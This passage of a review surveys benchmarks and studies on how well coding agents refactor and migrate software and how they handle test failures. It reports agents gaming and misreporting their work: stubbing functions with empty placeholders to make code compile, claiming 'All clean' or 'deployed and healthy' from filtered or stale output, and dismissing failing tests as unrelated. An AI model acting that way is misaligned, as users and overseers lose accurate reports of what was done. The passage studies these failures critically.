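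After reading OpenAI's first audit, the researchers rewrote every task description and removed tests that required arbitrary details or checked things the description left out. They aimed for tests that pass if and only if the agent has done the refactoring correctly. The precise specifications are also meant to address the problem of taste, since the agent doesn't have to guess what somebody would prefer. But because the agent is told which refactoring to do, the benchmark doesn't test whether it could have found the refactoring on its own.

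The best model resolved 41.2% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 38.8% at an average cost of $4.77 per task, and GLM-5 resolved 36.5% at $0.24. Failed attempts consistently changed fewer files than the developers had, so the agents seem to have left many refactorings unfinished.

Tests can detect an unfinished refactoring when the missing part affects something they use. All the tasks come from commits in which the developers changed test files along with the code, so the tests can call a function by its new name or load a file from its new location, and they fail if it isn't there. But tests only check what happens when the code runs. In the library program, a test that confirms `overdue_fine` exists and gives the right answer would pass with both stray copies still in place. Some of the 41.2% may therefore be incomplete in ways the tests cannot detect.

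### Speed as the measure of success

*FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests refactoring that is meant to make programs faster. The researchers argue that companies rarely risk changing working code for style, but often do so to save time or computing costs. Speed can also be measured without agreement on what good code looks like. The benchmark has 60 tasks, ranging from an 18-line function to a 48,000-line repository. Half require a faster version in the same language, and half require a rewrite in another.

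A submission must pass three checks in order: it must use only permitted components, behave exactly like the original on hidden inputs, and run faster. The researchers time both versions on several workloads and use the smallest improvement. That improvement must exceed the variation they see when they time the original program against itself, typically about 7%. An agent that returns the code unchanged therefore fails, even though the code passes every behavioural test.

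Six models attempted each task three times, for a total of 1,080 runs. In 774 of them, or 72%, the new program behaved like the old one. But 208 of these programs were slower than the original and another 237 showed no difference beyond the usual variation, which left 329 successes, or 30%. The 445 programs that kept their behaviour without a verified gain make up 41.2% of all runs. (The best resolve rate on SWE-Bench ProMax happens to be the same number, but the two have nothing to do with each other.)

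| Model | Single-attempt success | Success in all three attempts | Success in at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40.0% | 31.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.4% | 16.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30.6% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 26.1% | 6.7% | 46.7% |

Results also varied widely between attempts. Fable 5 sped up nearly half of the programs at least once, but only one in fifteen on every attempt. The tasks were feasible, since expert solutions passed all the checks and ran 1.84 times as fast as the originals on average.

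Many agents failed because they didn't measure properly. Wang and colleagues found that agents often tidied code that took little time to run, or relied on small timing tests that gave misleading results. In a further experiment, agents received measured running times over several rounds of work, and their success rate rose from 16.0% to 40.0%. This result is more encouraging than that of the SlopCodeBench prompts, though speed is much easier to report to an agent than design quality.

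The benchmark does not grade maintainability. A fast program passes even if nobody can understand it. A complete repair of how the library calculates fines would fail because it wouldn't make anything faster. The behavioural check can catch only the errors that its inputs trigger, and the typical task has 57 tests.

Agents that worked in the original language kept the behaviour intact in 86.5% of runs but achieved a verified gain in only 17.8%. Rewrites in another language succeeded more often, in about 43% of runs, because a compiled language can be much faster. They also broke things more often. For single modules, 65.0% of the rewrites behaved like the original, but for packages, which typically have over a thousand lines, only 32.6% did. Moving a whole repository to another technology is a larger job of the same kind, and the old behaviour is harder to check.

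## How can one tell whether a migration succeeded?

A migration moves software to a different technology while keeping its behaviour the same. Organisations migrate when the old technology makes their software insecure or hard to maintain. *CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu et al., 2026) cites practitioners who report that, when changing languages, showing that the new program behaves like the old one takes more effort than writing it.

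Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, tested agents on 20 migrations of real open-source projects. Each migration changes part of the project's stack, the technologies it relies on. Seven change the programming language, seven the framework, three the platform on which the program runs, and three the build system, which turns source code into a finished product. One task is to rewrite the compression library zlib from C to Java, and another is to move a web application from the Vue framework to React. The projects range from about 800 to 358,000 lines, and the agent has a time limit of 6 to 30 hours, depending on the task, and no internet access.

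By the researchers' definition, a migration succeeds if two conditions hold:

1. The new stack builds the product, and the old stack is gone from both the repository and the build.
2. The product's observable behaviour is the same as before.

Observable behaviour is whatever someone can see from outside the finished product, such as a command's output and exit status, a server's responses, or the files an installer creates.

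### Why an untouched project passes every test

An agent that changes nothing passes the tests, as with a refactoring. Suppose the library from the previous section wants to move its fines program from Python to Go. A test that expects a fine of 500 cents for a book 30 days overdue passes on both the old Python program and a correct Go version.

The same holds for any behavioural test:

1. A behavioural test looks only at observable behaviour, so two products that behave identically get the same result.
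2. A correct migration behaves identically to the original, by the second condition above.
3. The original therefore gets the same result as a correct migration on every behavioural test.
4. A fair test has to accept every correct migration, so it also accepts the original.
5. An agent that changes nothing hands back the original, and passes every fair test.

Adding more tests cannot solve this problem. Any new test that the Python program fails would have to expect a different fine, so a correct Go version would fail it too. Bug fixes don't have this problem, because a fail-to-pass test is designed to fail on the original code.

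Hong and colleagues call the problem "blindness". Their own recorded checks have it too, which they confirm for each task by scoring the original code against the checks and rejecting the task unless the code gets full marks. An agent can also get full marks by writing a thin layer in the new language that passes every call to the old code. To detect either case, someone has to look at the source code and what the build compiles.

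### An audit, 130,118 checks and six adversaries

The benchmark therefore grades each migration in three stages, starting with an audit of the code. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new versions and answers five to ten questions about them, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. The migration scores zero if it fails any question.

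The second stage checks whether the migrated version behaves like the original. The researchers ran each original project on many inputs and recorded 130,118 results across the 20 tasks. The migrated version must reproduce every result for its task. The agent cannot see these checks while it works, but it has the original and can compare the two versions itself.

In the third stage, six coding agents receive both the original and migrated versions and have an hour each to find a difference in behaviour. Five search an assigned area, such as the addresses to which a server responds, and the sixth can look anywhere. A difference counts only if the agent supplies a test that passes on the original and fails on the migrated version, and the result repeats three times. Each task also excludes certain differences, such as how the program arranges its data internally.

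The score for one attempt is:

score = A × B × (0.4 + 0.6 × s/6)

A is 1 if the migration passes the audit and 0 if it fails. B is 1 if it passes every recorded check and 0 otherwise. s is the number of agents, out of six, that find no difference. If A and B are both 1 and four of the six agents find no difference, the migration scores 1 × 1 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 4/6) = 0.8. The researchers accept a migration as complete only if it scores 1, which requires all six agents to find no difference.

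### What happened in 520 attempts

Hong and colleagues tested eight models at various effort settings, giving 26 configurations. Each configuration attempted each task once, for 520 runs in total. The table shows how many runs got through each stage, with the average score out of 100.

| Kind of migration | Runs | Passed the audit | Also passed every check | Survived all three stages | Average score |
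|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build system | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 | 31.4 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 | 17.2 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 | 12.0 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 | 5.6 |
| All | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 | 13.4 |

Another 30 runs passed every recorded check but failed the audit. With the checks alone, the benchmark would have accepted 118 runs: these 30, the 28 that passed all three stages, and 60 in which at least one of the six agents found a difference. Far more runs, 252, passed the audit but failed at least one check. Most agents that failed had attempted the migration and broken something.

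The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting, scored 47.0. It completed five of the 20 migrations, and the rest of its score came from partial credit for six more in which an agent found a difference. GPT-5.6 Sol came next with 28.5. Every configuration failed to complete the same 13 tasks.

Agents did better at migrating build systems than languages, probably because they can leave most of a program's code alone when they change how it is built. A language rewrite replaces all the code, and any rewritten line could change the program's behaviour. But the benchmark has only three build-system tasks, and their results varied widely. The cryptography package PyCryptodome averaged 64.6 and accounts for all six completed build-system migrations, while libsodium, another cryptography library, averaged 4.2. With three other projects, the gap between build systems and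 languages might be much smaller or larger.

### Failing one check in 21,769

Among the runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the recorded checks, but only 26% passed all of them. Across all 520 runs, 18 failed exactly one check.

Four models scored zero on the move from Vue to React because of one failure in 21,769 checks. The original application sends a visitor who opens the front page at `/` to `/#/`, but the new versions left the address at `/`. Hong and colleagues say that this change breaks every bookmark and shared link. That may be an exaggeration, because the new versions passed all the other checks, some of which probably opened other pages by their addresses.

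Five models failed one of the 381 checks on PyCryptodome. The cryptography passed its checks, but the package description was blank, so the project's page on the Python Package Index, where people look for Python software, would have been empty.

The differences that agents found in the third stage were often more obscure. For example, the original go-yaml, which reads a common configuration file format, accepts a comma instead of a decimal point in a time, as in `21:59:43,10`, but the Zig version treated the same entry as ordinary text. Half of the successful searches took 17 minutes or less.

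The researchers defend scoring all this as zero by arguing that a library that is wrong once in a thousand calls cannot simply replace the old one, because another program may depend on that call. This argument is convincing for zlib but less so for a blank description, which a maintainer could probably fix in minutes after noticing it. All-or-nothing scoring measures how often an agent delivers a finished migration without help, but an agent can score zero with almost all of the work left to do or almost none.

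Passing every check is also easier on some projects than on others. The application that moved from Vue to React has about 2,300 lines of code and 21,769 checks, while the route planner GraphHopper has almost 95,000 lines and 113 checks.

### Did the audit reject the right migrations?

The audit relies on a language model's judgement, so Hong and colleagues asked two software researchers to judge 156 runs from six of the tasks by the same criteria. The researchers and the model agreed on 140 runs, or 89.7%. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model rejected a migration that the researcher considered genuine. These 14 disagreements barely affect the final results, because 12 of the runs failed a recorded check anyway. However, only one researcher judged each run, so it is unclear how often two people would have disagreed.

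The most debatable rejections concern a task in which agents had to rewrite cmark, a C library that reads the text format Markdown, in Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors, except in code marked as unsafe. In five runs, the agent removed the C and wrote Rust that passed all 4,184 checks. These runs still failed the audit because the agent had copied the structure of the C code almost statement by statement, including its manual memory management.

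The paper counts these five among the 30 runs that passed the checks by "skipping the migration". Yet they seem to meet the paper's own first condition for a migration, since the product was built from Rust and the C was gone. At least five of the 30 runs were therefore quite different from an untouched project. They lacked memory safety, which is the main reason to move such a library to Rust. That may well be a good reason to reject them, but memory safety is a further requirement about the quality of the new code. The human judges reached nearly the same verdicts on cmark, but they worked from the same criteria.

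Some of the 20 tasks may also be impossible. The researchers did not write a correct migration for each task, and confirmed only that the original passes its own checks. Agents completed seven tasks, so those are feasible. Some of the other 13 may just be hard, while others may include a check that no reasonable version on the new stack would pass.

Each configuration attempted each task only once, so small differences in score mean little. Opus 5 scored 34.5 at the high effort setting, 47.0 at the next and 31.0 at the maximum, and this variation could easily be chance. Ranking models by their best setting also favours those with more settings, and Opus 5 had five while Kimi K3 had one. Even so, Opus 5's average over its five settings was 32.3, higher than any other model's best score. None of the models tested was as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

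The number of completed migrations also depends on which agents search for differences. Two of the six agents used Opus 5, and each found a difference in more than half of the migrations it examined. The other four found differences in about a quarter of theirs. Without the two stronger agents, 46 runs would have counted as complete instead of 28, so a better model might find differences in migrations that count as complete now.

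### Applications that compile but don't work

The tasks in *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) are known to be possible because experienced Java developers wrote each of its 34 applications in three frameworks for business software (Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus). All three versions of an application pass equivalent tests, which use it from outside as a person or another program would. An agent receives one version and has to produce another, which gives six migrations per application and 204 in total.

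The new version must compile, start in an environment set up for the new framework, and pass the tests. A successful build alone is weak evidence that a migration worked. On the five largest applications, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 produced versions that compiled 87% of the time and started 40% of the time, but the test pass rate was only 12%. Across all 204 migrations and five agents, only one migrated application passed every test.

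Success rates also varied by target framework. Only 2% of migrations to Jakarta EE passed the behavioural tests, compared with 12% to Spring and 14% to Quarkus. 57% of migrations to Jakarta EE did not compile.

Starting the application in the new environment can catch an agent that changed nothing, because the old application may not run there. But the scoring rule doesn't require the agent to remove the old framework. The models tested here are also older than most of those Hong and colleagues used, so newer agents might do better.

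### Four features that no test covered

An agent can also remove the old technology completely but omit some of the program's features. Habibi and colleagues built a system of several agents to look for such omissions. They tested it by having it rewrite a 15,554-line Python program in Rust. The program, xcvrd, manages the plug-in optical modules in network switches.

The system divides the work into portions. After each portion, one agent runs the tests for it and all the earlier ones, and another agent repairs any failures. Fixed rules determine whether the work continues or stops, so an agent cannot end the job by announcing that it is finished. When the planned work is done, an agent with no tool for editing files compares the old and new programs part by part. Anything it finds missing is added to the plan as new work.

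On xcvrd, this comparison found four missing behaviours that none of the 105 tests covered. For instance, the original waits for a newly inserted module to settle before acting on it, and it accepts command-line options that the Rust version lacked. The port could have passed every test without these behaviours, but it would still have failed Hong and colleagues' second condition, because a user of the program could observe all four.

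After the additional work, the port passed all 105 tests. With the same model, an earlier multi-agent system passed 53 and a single agent passed 27. This comparison favours the new system because it used the tests to direct its repairs and was then graded on them. The other agents could run the tests but had no procedure for using them systematically. The agent that compares the two programs can also overlook things, so its approval does not prove that the port is complete. The researchers tested the port on a simulated switch and do not report putting it into service.

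### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, agents moved a much larger program to another language, and people are already using the result. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner originally wrote Bun in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks. He supervised Claude Code, running an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5, as it ported all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

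He first spent about three hours with Claude working on a guide to translating patterns in the Zig code into Rust. He then tried the procedure on three files before extending it to all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and at least two others reviewed it for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. At the busiest times, about 64 agents worked at once.

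The agents had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors before they could run any tests. At first, some got the code to compile by replacing functions with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed and changed the reviewers' instructions, and the agents stopped within hours. He generally corrected the procedure instead of editing the code himself.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running and merged the port once they passed on all six platforms.

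This seems hard to reconcile with the 5.6 points that agents averaged on language migrations in SWE Refactor Bench. One important difference is that Bun's agents could see which tests failed and keep working until they passed. The benchmark hides its checks, so an agent with one failure left never learns of it. In Bun's migration, a person who knew the program also watched the work and intervened when the procedure went wrong.

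Sumner also spent far more on computation. At list prices, the port cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Opus 5 at its best setting cost about $75 per benchmark task, or less than 0.2 cents per line of the original projects. The per-line figures are not fully comparable, because many benchmark tasks leave most of the code unchanged, but they differ by more than a factor of 100.

The standard of success was also different. Sumner had the agents write Rust that looked like a direct translation of the Zig so that his team would still recognise the code, and he planned to improve it later. An audit like the one for cmark might have rejected the port for that reason. When he wrote his account, about 4% of the Rust code was marked unsafe, some of it necessarily, because the program uses C and C++ libraries. A literal translation followed by gradual improvement may be the more sensible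 choice for a team that has to keep maintaining the program.

The tests also missed faults in the port. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all of which his team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a result and added a file to a list. The Zig version ran this line in every build, but Rust leaves such checks out of release builds, so the file was never added and part of the tool for previewing web pages broke. In another regression, a placeholder left by an agent cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Either regression could have served as a counterexample in the benchmark's third stage.

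Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one and runs certain programs 2% to 5% faster. These figures are his own, his employer sells the model used, and a company has less reason to report a failed migration than a successful one. His estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year is a guess. One success doesn't show how often the same procedure would work on other programs.

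Sumner says that Claude Code has run on the port since 17 June 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer, provides independent evidence that the port is in use. In July he searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the version number of the new Bun and the names of 563 Rust files. At that point, more than two months after Sumner had merged the new version, Bun's own users could get it only as a preview.

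## What happens in the agent's loop when a test fails?

Sumner's agents could port Bun because each failing test gave them something specific to fix. This only works if the model receives the failure and acts on it.

In the earlier library program, a stray copy of the fines rule is still in `reminder`. An agent that has to raise the maximum fine from €5 to €8 changes only `overdue_fine`. One test checks that the reminder for a book 30 days overdue states a fine of 600 cents. When the agent runs the tests, this one fails because the reminder still states 500.

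The test runner, pytest, prints the expected and actual text and a summary such as "1 failed, 40 passed", then returns an exit status of 1. The harness adds the printed text to the prompt, usually with the exit status, and shortens the text if it is very long. After reading the result, the model can repair `reminder`, run the test again, change the test, treat the failure as unrelated to its work, or stop.

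Changing a test is sometimes right. An older test may expect `overdue_fine(30)` to return 500, which was correct under the old maximum. The agent should change the expected value to 600. If the agent instead changed the reminder test to expect 500, the tests would also pass, but borrowers would get the wrong amount.

### A pipeline that hides the failure

Test output can run to thousands of lines, so an agent may keep only the end of it. It does this with a pipe, written `|`, which sends the output of one command to another. By default, Bash gives a pipeline the exit status of its last command. In this example the last command is `tail`, which succeeds as long as it can print the final line:

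```bash
pytest tests/test_fines.py | tail -n 1
echo $?    # prints 0, although a test failed
```

The symbol `$?` stands for the most recent exit status. An option called pipefail makes the pipeline fail if any command in it fails:

```bash
set -o pipefail
pytest tests/test_fines.py | tail -n 1
echo $?    # prints 1
```

Even without pipefail, the line that `tail` prints still mentions the failed test, so a model that reads it can notice the failure, but a script that checks only the exit status will miss it. Using `head` usually removes the summary as well, because it keeps the beginning of the output instead of the end. Pipefail does not help with `pytest; echo finished`, where the exit status of `echo` replaces that of `pytest`. It can also report a failure when no test has failed, if `head` stops reading while the tests are still printing.

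*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) reports agents losing test results in this way. In its experiment, the instruction file, which holds project notes for the agent to follow, gave a test path that no longer existed. Pytest had nothing to run and returned an error, but the shell reported success because the agents had piped the output to `tail` or `head`. With the model Sonnet, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests in 19 of 40 runs. With Haiku, the agent added `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages, in 16 of 38 runs. The outdated path did not change how often the agents fixed the bug, so an empty first check evidently did little harm on these tasks. It would matter more if the first fix were wrong and the agent checked nothing else.

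### Tests that never ran and output that never arrived

Pytest looks for tests in files whose names begin with `test_` or end with `_test.py`, so it ignores a new test in `fines_check.py`. If the project's 40 other tests pass, the run succeeds, and the only clue that the new test did not run is that the number of tests has not gone up.

A timeout can also leave a test without a result. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) stops any command that prints nothing for 60 seconds, and a slow test may well print nothing for that long. The slow test and any tests due to run after it then have no result. If the agent then runs only the quick tests and they pass, that doesn't show whether the slow one would pass.

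The same harness cuts output longer than 30,000 characters to the first 10,000 and the last 10,000. Pytest prints its summary at the end, so the summary is kept, but the explanation of a failure may be in the part that the harness removed. The remaining output then shows that a test failed but not why, and the model has to run only that test again.

Shortening does more damage when another command uses the shortened text. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) describes a tool that condenses command output to save money. In one round of trials, there were four genuine failures with part of the tool switched on. In all four, the agent had piped condensed search results into a command that counted them. The researchers changed the tool to leave piped output alone. They also recommend treating test output and error traces differently from repetitive text, because a single line may contain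 the information the agent needs.

An agent can also remove that line itself. In case r6827 from the study by Yang and colleagues, an agent ran Biome, which checks code for formatting faults and likely errors, and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The only line left was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean".

That line means that Biome finished and changed nothing. Biome can print it after a list of faults, which the agent's filter would have removed. A later check found a formatting error. The agent's build and localization checks had succeeded, so it was wrong only about Biome.

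### Misreading the result

Complete output is useful only if the model interprets it correctly. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) examined 120 runs of three older agents and labelled how each result affected the agent's next thought. RepairAgent misread the result in about 3.4% of these thoughts and OpenHands in about 3.3%, for example by treating an error as a sign that the bug was fixed. These agents averaged 34 and 29 steps per run, so a typical run contained about one misreading. The third agent had none, but it didn't run tests.

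Most of these misreadings probably did not cause the run to fail. In RepairAgent, they were slightly more common in successful runs (4.0%) than in failed ones (3.3%), although the sample had only about ten successful runs per agent. An agent that misreads one result can still correct itself when it sees the next.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025 on Terminal-Bench and identified the error that led to each failure. Misread output accounted for 4.4% of these errors and carrying on despite contrary evidence for 4.1%, while unchecked assumptions accounted for 30.7%.

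Misreadings can be hard to separate from false assumptions, however. In one run, an agent tried to create a shared folder with `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and received the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that `sudo` was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually created the folder in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues count this as a false assumption, but the agent also misread the error message, so 4.4% probably understates how often misreading a result does serious harm.

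In another run, GPT-5 searched for a project's Git repository and tried to move into its folder. The command printed nothing, just as it would have if it had succeeded. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong folder and saw the first error at step 23, when Git reported that there was no repository there. Checking the exit status might not have helped. If the search found nothing, the command as printed in the paper would have left the agent in its current folder, and Bash would have returned zero, which signals success.

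Failed and successful runs contained visible error signals about equally often (72% and 74%). The agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. This suggests that agents often receive the information they need and don't use it. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers counted responses throughout successful runs, but in failed runs only up to the point after which the agent never recovered, at about step 12.

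An agent that responds to a test failure may still not fix it if it misdiagnoses the cause. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing something that was not the cause, and in another 15% it kept repeating an approach that had already failed.

Experiments with other kinds of tools suggest why a hidden exit status matters. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents recognised a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked. A failed test run that returns zero and prints no error is more like a plausible wrong value than an explicit error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents that invented an answer had usually accepted the faulty data when they first saw it, before retrying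 anything.

### Failures that disappear from a long session

The model may interpret a failure correctly but lose that information later, when the harness condenses a long conversation to fit the context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has run the tests, seen the failure and decided on a fix when the context window fills up. The agent may fail to fix the bug if the condensed version keeps the decision but not the details of the failure, and it may not apply the fix if the condensed version keeps the details but not the decision.

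*Slipstream* (2026) reports a case in which a coding agent had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave another alone. After the harness condensed the conversation, the agent removed a function everywhere, which broke the code and made tests fail.

A summary can also record a guess as a fact. Suppose the library agent suspects that outdated test data is making the reminder test fail. If the summary records this as the cause, the agent may never look at `reminder`. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. The failed runs came from only ten scenarios, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

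*CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested how often agents fail when their sessions are condensed, using tasks that an agent had completed without condensing. Even with the four best models writing the summaries, agents failed 31.5% to 40.5% of these tasks. They would probably have failed some of them on a second attempt even without condensing, because the researchers had selected tasks on which the agent succeeded once. Condensing did the least harm on coding tasks, where 7.3% of tasks failed with all four models, compared with 32.0% of general workspace tasks. Condensing a coding session late did less harm than condensing it early, which the researchers attribute to the tests having already run.

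### A healthy service running the old code

The model can also attribute a correct result to the wrong version of the code. In case r4587 from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but the result was for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started.

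The health check therefore provided no evidence about whether the fix worked. The agent could have discovered this by comparing the commit in the result with the one it had just pushed. A similar mistake can happen on a single computer. If a project has an installed copy of its own code and the tests load that copy instead of the edited files, they will pass or fail regardless of what the agent has changed.

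### Running a test until it passes

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on the time of day or a slow network. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research in which 2% to 16% of test failures in large projects were flaky. Rerunning a failed test is therefore reasonable, but a pass on the second attempt does not prove the code is right, because real faults can be intermittent too.

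Suppose the library agent introduces a fault that loses a loan when two desks save at the same moment, and this makes a test fail 70% of the time. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, in three runs and 83% in five. An agent that reruns the test and stops at the first pass will therefore probably accept the faulty code. If it required all three runs to pass, it would accept the fault only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the time. These two rules correspond to pass@3 and pass^3, applied to a test instead of an agent.

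The agent can also run the test several times on the code from before the change. If the fault was already there, the test would again have only a 2.7% chance of passing three times in a row, so three passes are good evidence that the agent caused the failure.

Agents may also add flaky tests of their own. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic analysis flagged agent-written tests as possibly flaky at an average rate of 0.435, compared with 0.301 for human-written ones. The agents' tests relied more on random values and on reading and writing files. These features are warning signs, but many tests that have them are stable.

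### How little a passing self-test reveals

The best evidence on how far an agent's own test results can be trusted comes from *FEATUREARC*, a Tencent study (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that tested ten agents on 73 software features taken from the histories of 53 open-source repositories. The agent builds each feature in 2 to 10 stages, with 263 stages across all the features. It receives the specification for one stage at a time and keeps its code and conversation throughout. Hidden tests grade every stage, but the agent never learns the result and has to build the next stage on its existing code, even if that code failed. At the end, further hidden tests check the whole feature.

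The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of features. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of features. When features had five or more stages, the agents completed them in only 1.5% of runs.

A stage ended "green" if the agent's last test command passed and "red" if it failed. Of all stages, 73.8% ended green, and 52.7% of those passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests. About 14% ended red, and 45.2% of those passed the hidden tests too. The rest had no clear result, for instance because the agent ran no tests. The pass rate across all stages was 50.4%, so a green ending barely raises the estimated chance that a stage passed the hidden tests.

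A likelihood ratio expresses this in one number. It divides the chance of seeing a green result when the code is right by the chance of seeing one when the code is wrong. The published percentages imply that about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests had ended green, as had about 70% of those that failed. The ratio is 77/70, or about 1.1. Multiplying the odds of success before seeing the result by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

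(50.4 / 49.6) × 1.1 ≈ 1.1, which corresponds to a chance of about 53%.

A ratio of 1 would mean that a green result carried no information. The ratio for a red result is about 0.8, which is only slightly more informative.

| Model | Stages ending green | Passed hidden tests after green | Passed hidden tests after red | Earlier error unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.3% | 68.6% | 68.1% | 95.2% |
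| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 54.5% | 46.4% | 95.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 51.0% | 94.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 67.7% | 44.9% | 48.0% | 98.2% |
| All ten agents | 73.8% | 52.7% | 45.2% | 94.9% |

With Kimi K3, stages that ended red did slightly better than those that ended green. The difference may be chance, since each agent had only about 37 red stages on average.

The relationship is probably weak because agents tend to keep working until their tests pass. Both correct and incorrect code therefore end with passing tests, and the final result mainly reflects when the agent decided to stop. Running the tests may still have helped, since earlier failures may have led agents to errors that they then fixed, but the final result doesn't show how often that happened.

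### Dismissed failures and inherited errors

The agents dismissed most of the failures they did see. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with failing tests, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to a pre-existing fault. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

Some of these dismissals were probably right. The figures imply that about 166 red stages passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests. The agent dismissed the failure in all but 46 of the red stages, so at least 120 of the dismissed stages, more than a third, must have passed. But a stage could pass those tests and still have broken an older feature, and the agent could not tell whether it had without the extra run.

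Agents were even less likely to notice errors from earlier stages, missing them in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage. They noticed an earlier error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so finding errors seems to be harder for them than repairing them. The agents' tests rarely covered earlier stages, and nobody told the agents that anything was wrong. A developer who tried the feature between stages would probably have caught some of these errors.

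Agents passed the next stage's fail-to-pass tests 70.2% of the time after passing a stage and 22.6% of the time after failing one. Hard features alone could produce such a gap, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, where the rates were 72.6% and 29.0%. This comparison rules out differences in difficulty, but the gap could still arise because weaker agents failed both stages. For more direct evidence, the researchers examined the code and traced 72.9% of failed later stages at least partly to defects left by earlier ones.

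By comparison, later changes seldom broke working code. In 7.3% of the runs where every stage had passed its fail-to-pass tests, the feature failed the final version of those tests. Condensing the conversation also seems to have mattered much less than an inherited error. Pass rates were 47.6 points lower after a failed stage, but only about 5 to 6 points lower in stages where the conversation was condensed than in others of similar length.

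After a failed stage, 24.5% of green results led to a pass, compared with a pass rate of 22.6% for all stages after a failure. A green result therefore again raised the odds of a pass by a factor of only about 1.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that self-tests are least reliable at this point, but the tests were about as uninformative as usual, and fewer green results led to a pass because the code was more often wrong.

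Three language models labelled the runs, and a majority vote decided each label. The first author labelled a sample without seeing their answers, and in 56 of 60 cases agreed with them on whether the agent had noticed an earlier error. One of the three models was Tencent's own Hunyuan 4 Preview, which was also tested and had the lowest rate of unnoticed errors, at 90.2%. The majority vote limits any bias this introduced, and Hunyuan's rate was still high.

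### When the test repeats the mistake

An agent's tests can pass on wrong code even if it runs them and reads the results correctly. Suppose the library lets people return books up to three days late without a fine, but the agent misreads this and writes code that starts charging on the third day. If it then writes a test that expects a fine on the third day, the test will pass even though both the code and the test are wrong.

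FeatureArc contains many failures of this sort. In 68.4% of stages, the agent's checks at least tried out every behaviour the specification required. These stages passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the checks covered only some requirements.

The hidden tests might have been too strict, like those that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. To check, the first author examined 60 stages that did not follow a failed stage and in which the agent's checks covered everything and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the specifications stated the first requirement that the code failed. In 12, the requirement followed from the specifications, and in 14, from the existing code. None of the 60 failures began with an arbitrary requirement, although this is one person's judgement of their own benchmark.

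A test can also pass because it doesn't run the part of the software that fails. Developers often replace a slow or unpredictable component with a mock, a stand-in that gives prepared answers. A test of the library's reminders might use a mock email service that accepts every message, so it would pass even if the real service rejected the reminders because they had no address. In case r5260 from Yang and colleagues, an agent tested the startup of a rebuilt plugin with a mock in place of the program it connects to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

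Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, counted mocks in about 1.25 million commits made in 2025 to 2,168 repositories. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of non-agent commits. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the rest.

Projects differ in how much they use mocks, so Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other contributors to the same repository. In repositories where agents had made at least 50 commits, the typical rate was 36% for agents and 28% for other contributors, which the researchers class as a small difference. Where agents had made fewer commits, the rates were 27% and 24%, which they class as negligible. The other contributors' work may include unlabelled AI-written code, which would hide part of any difference.

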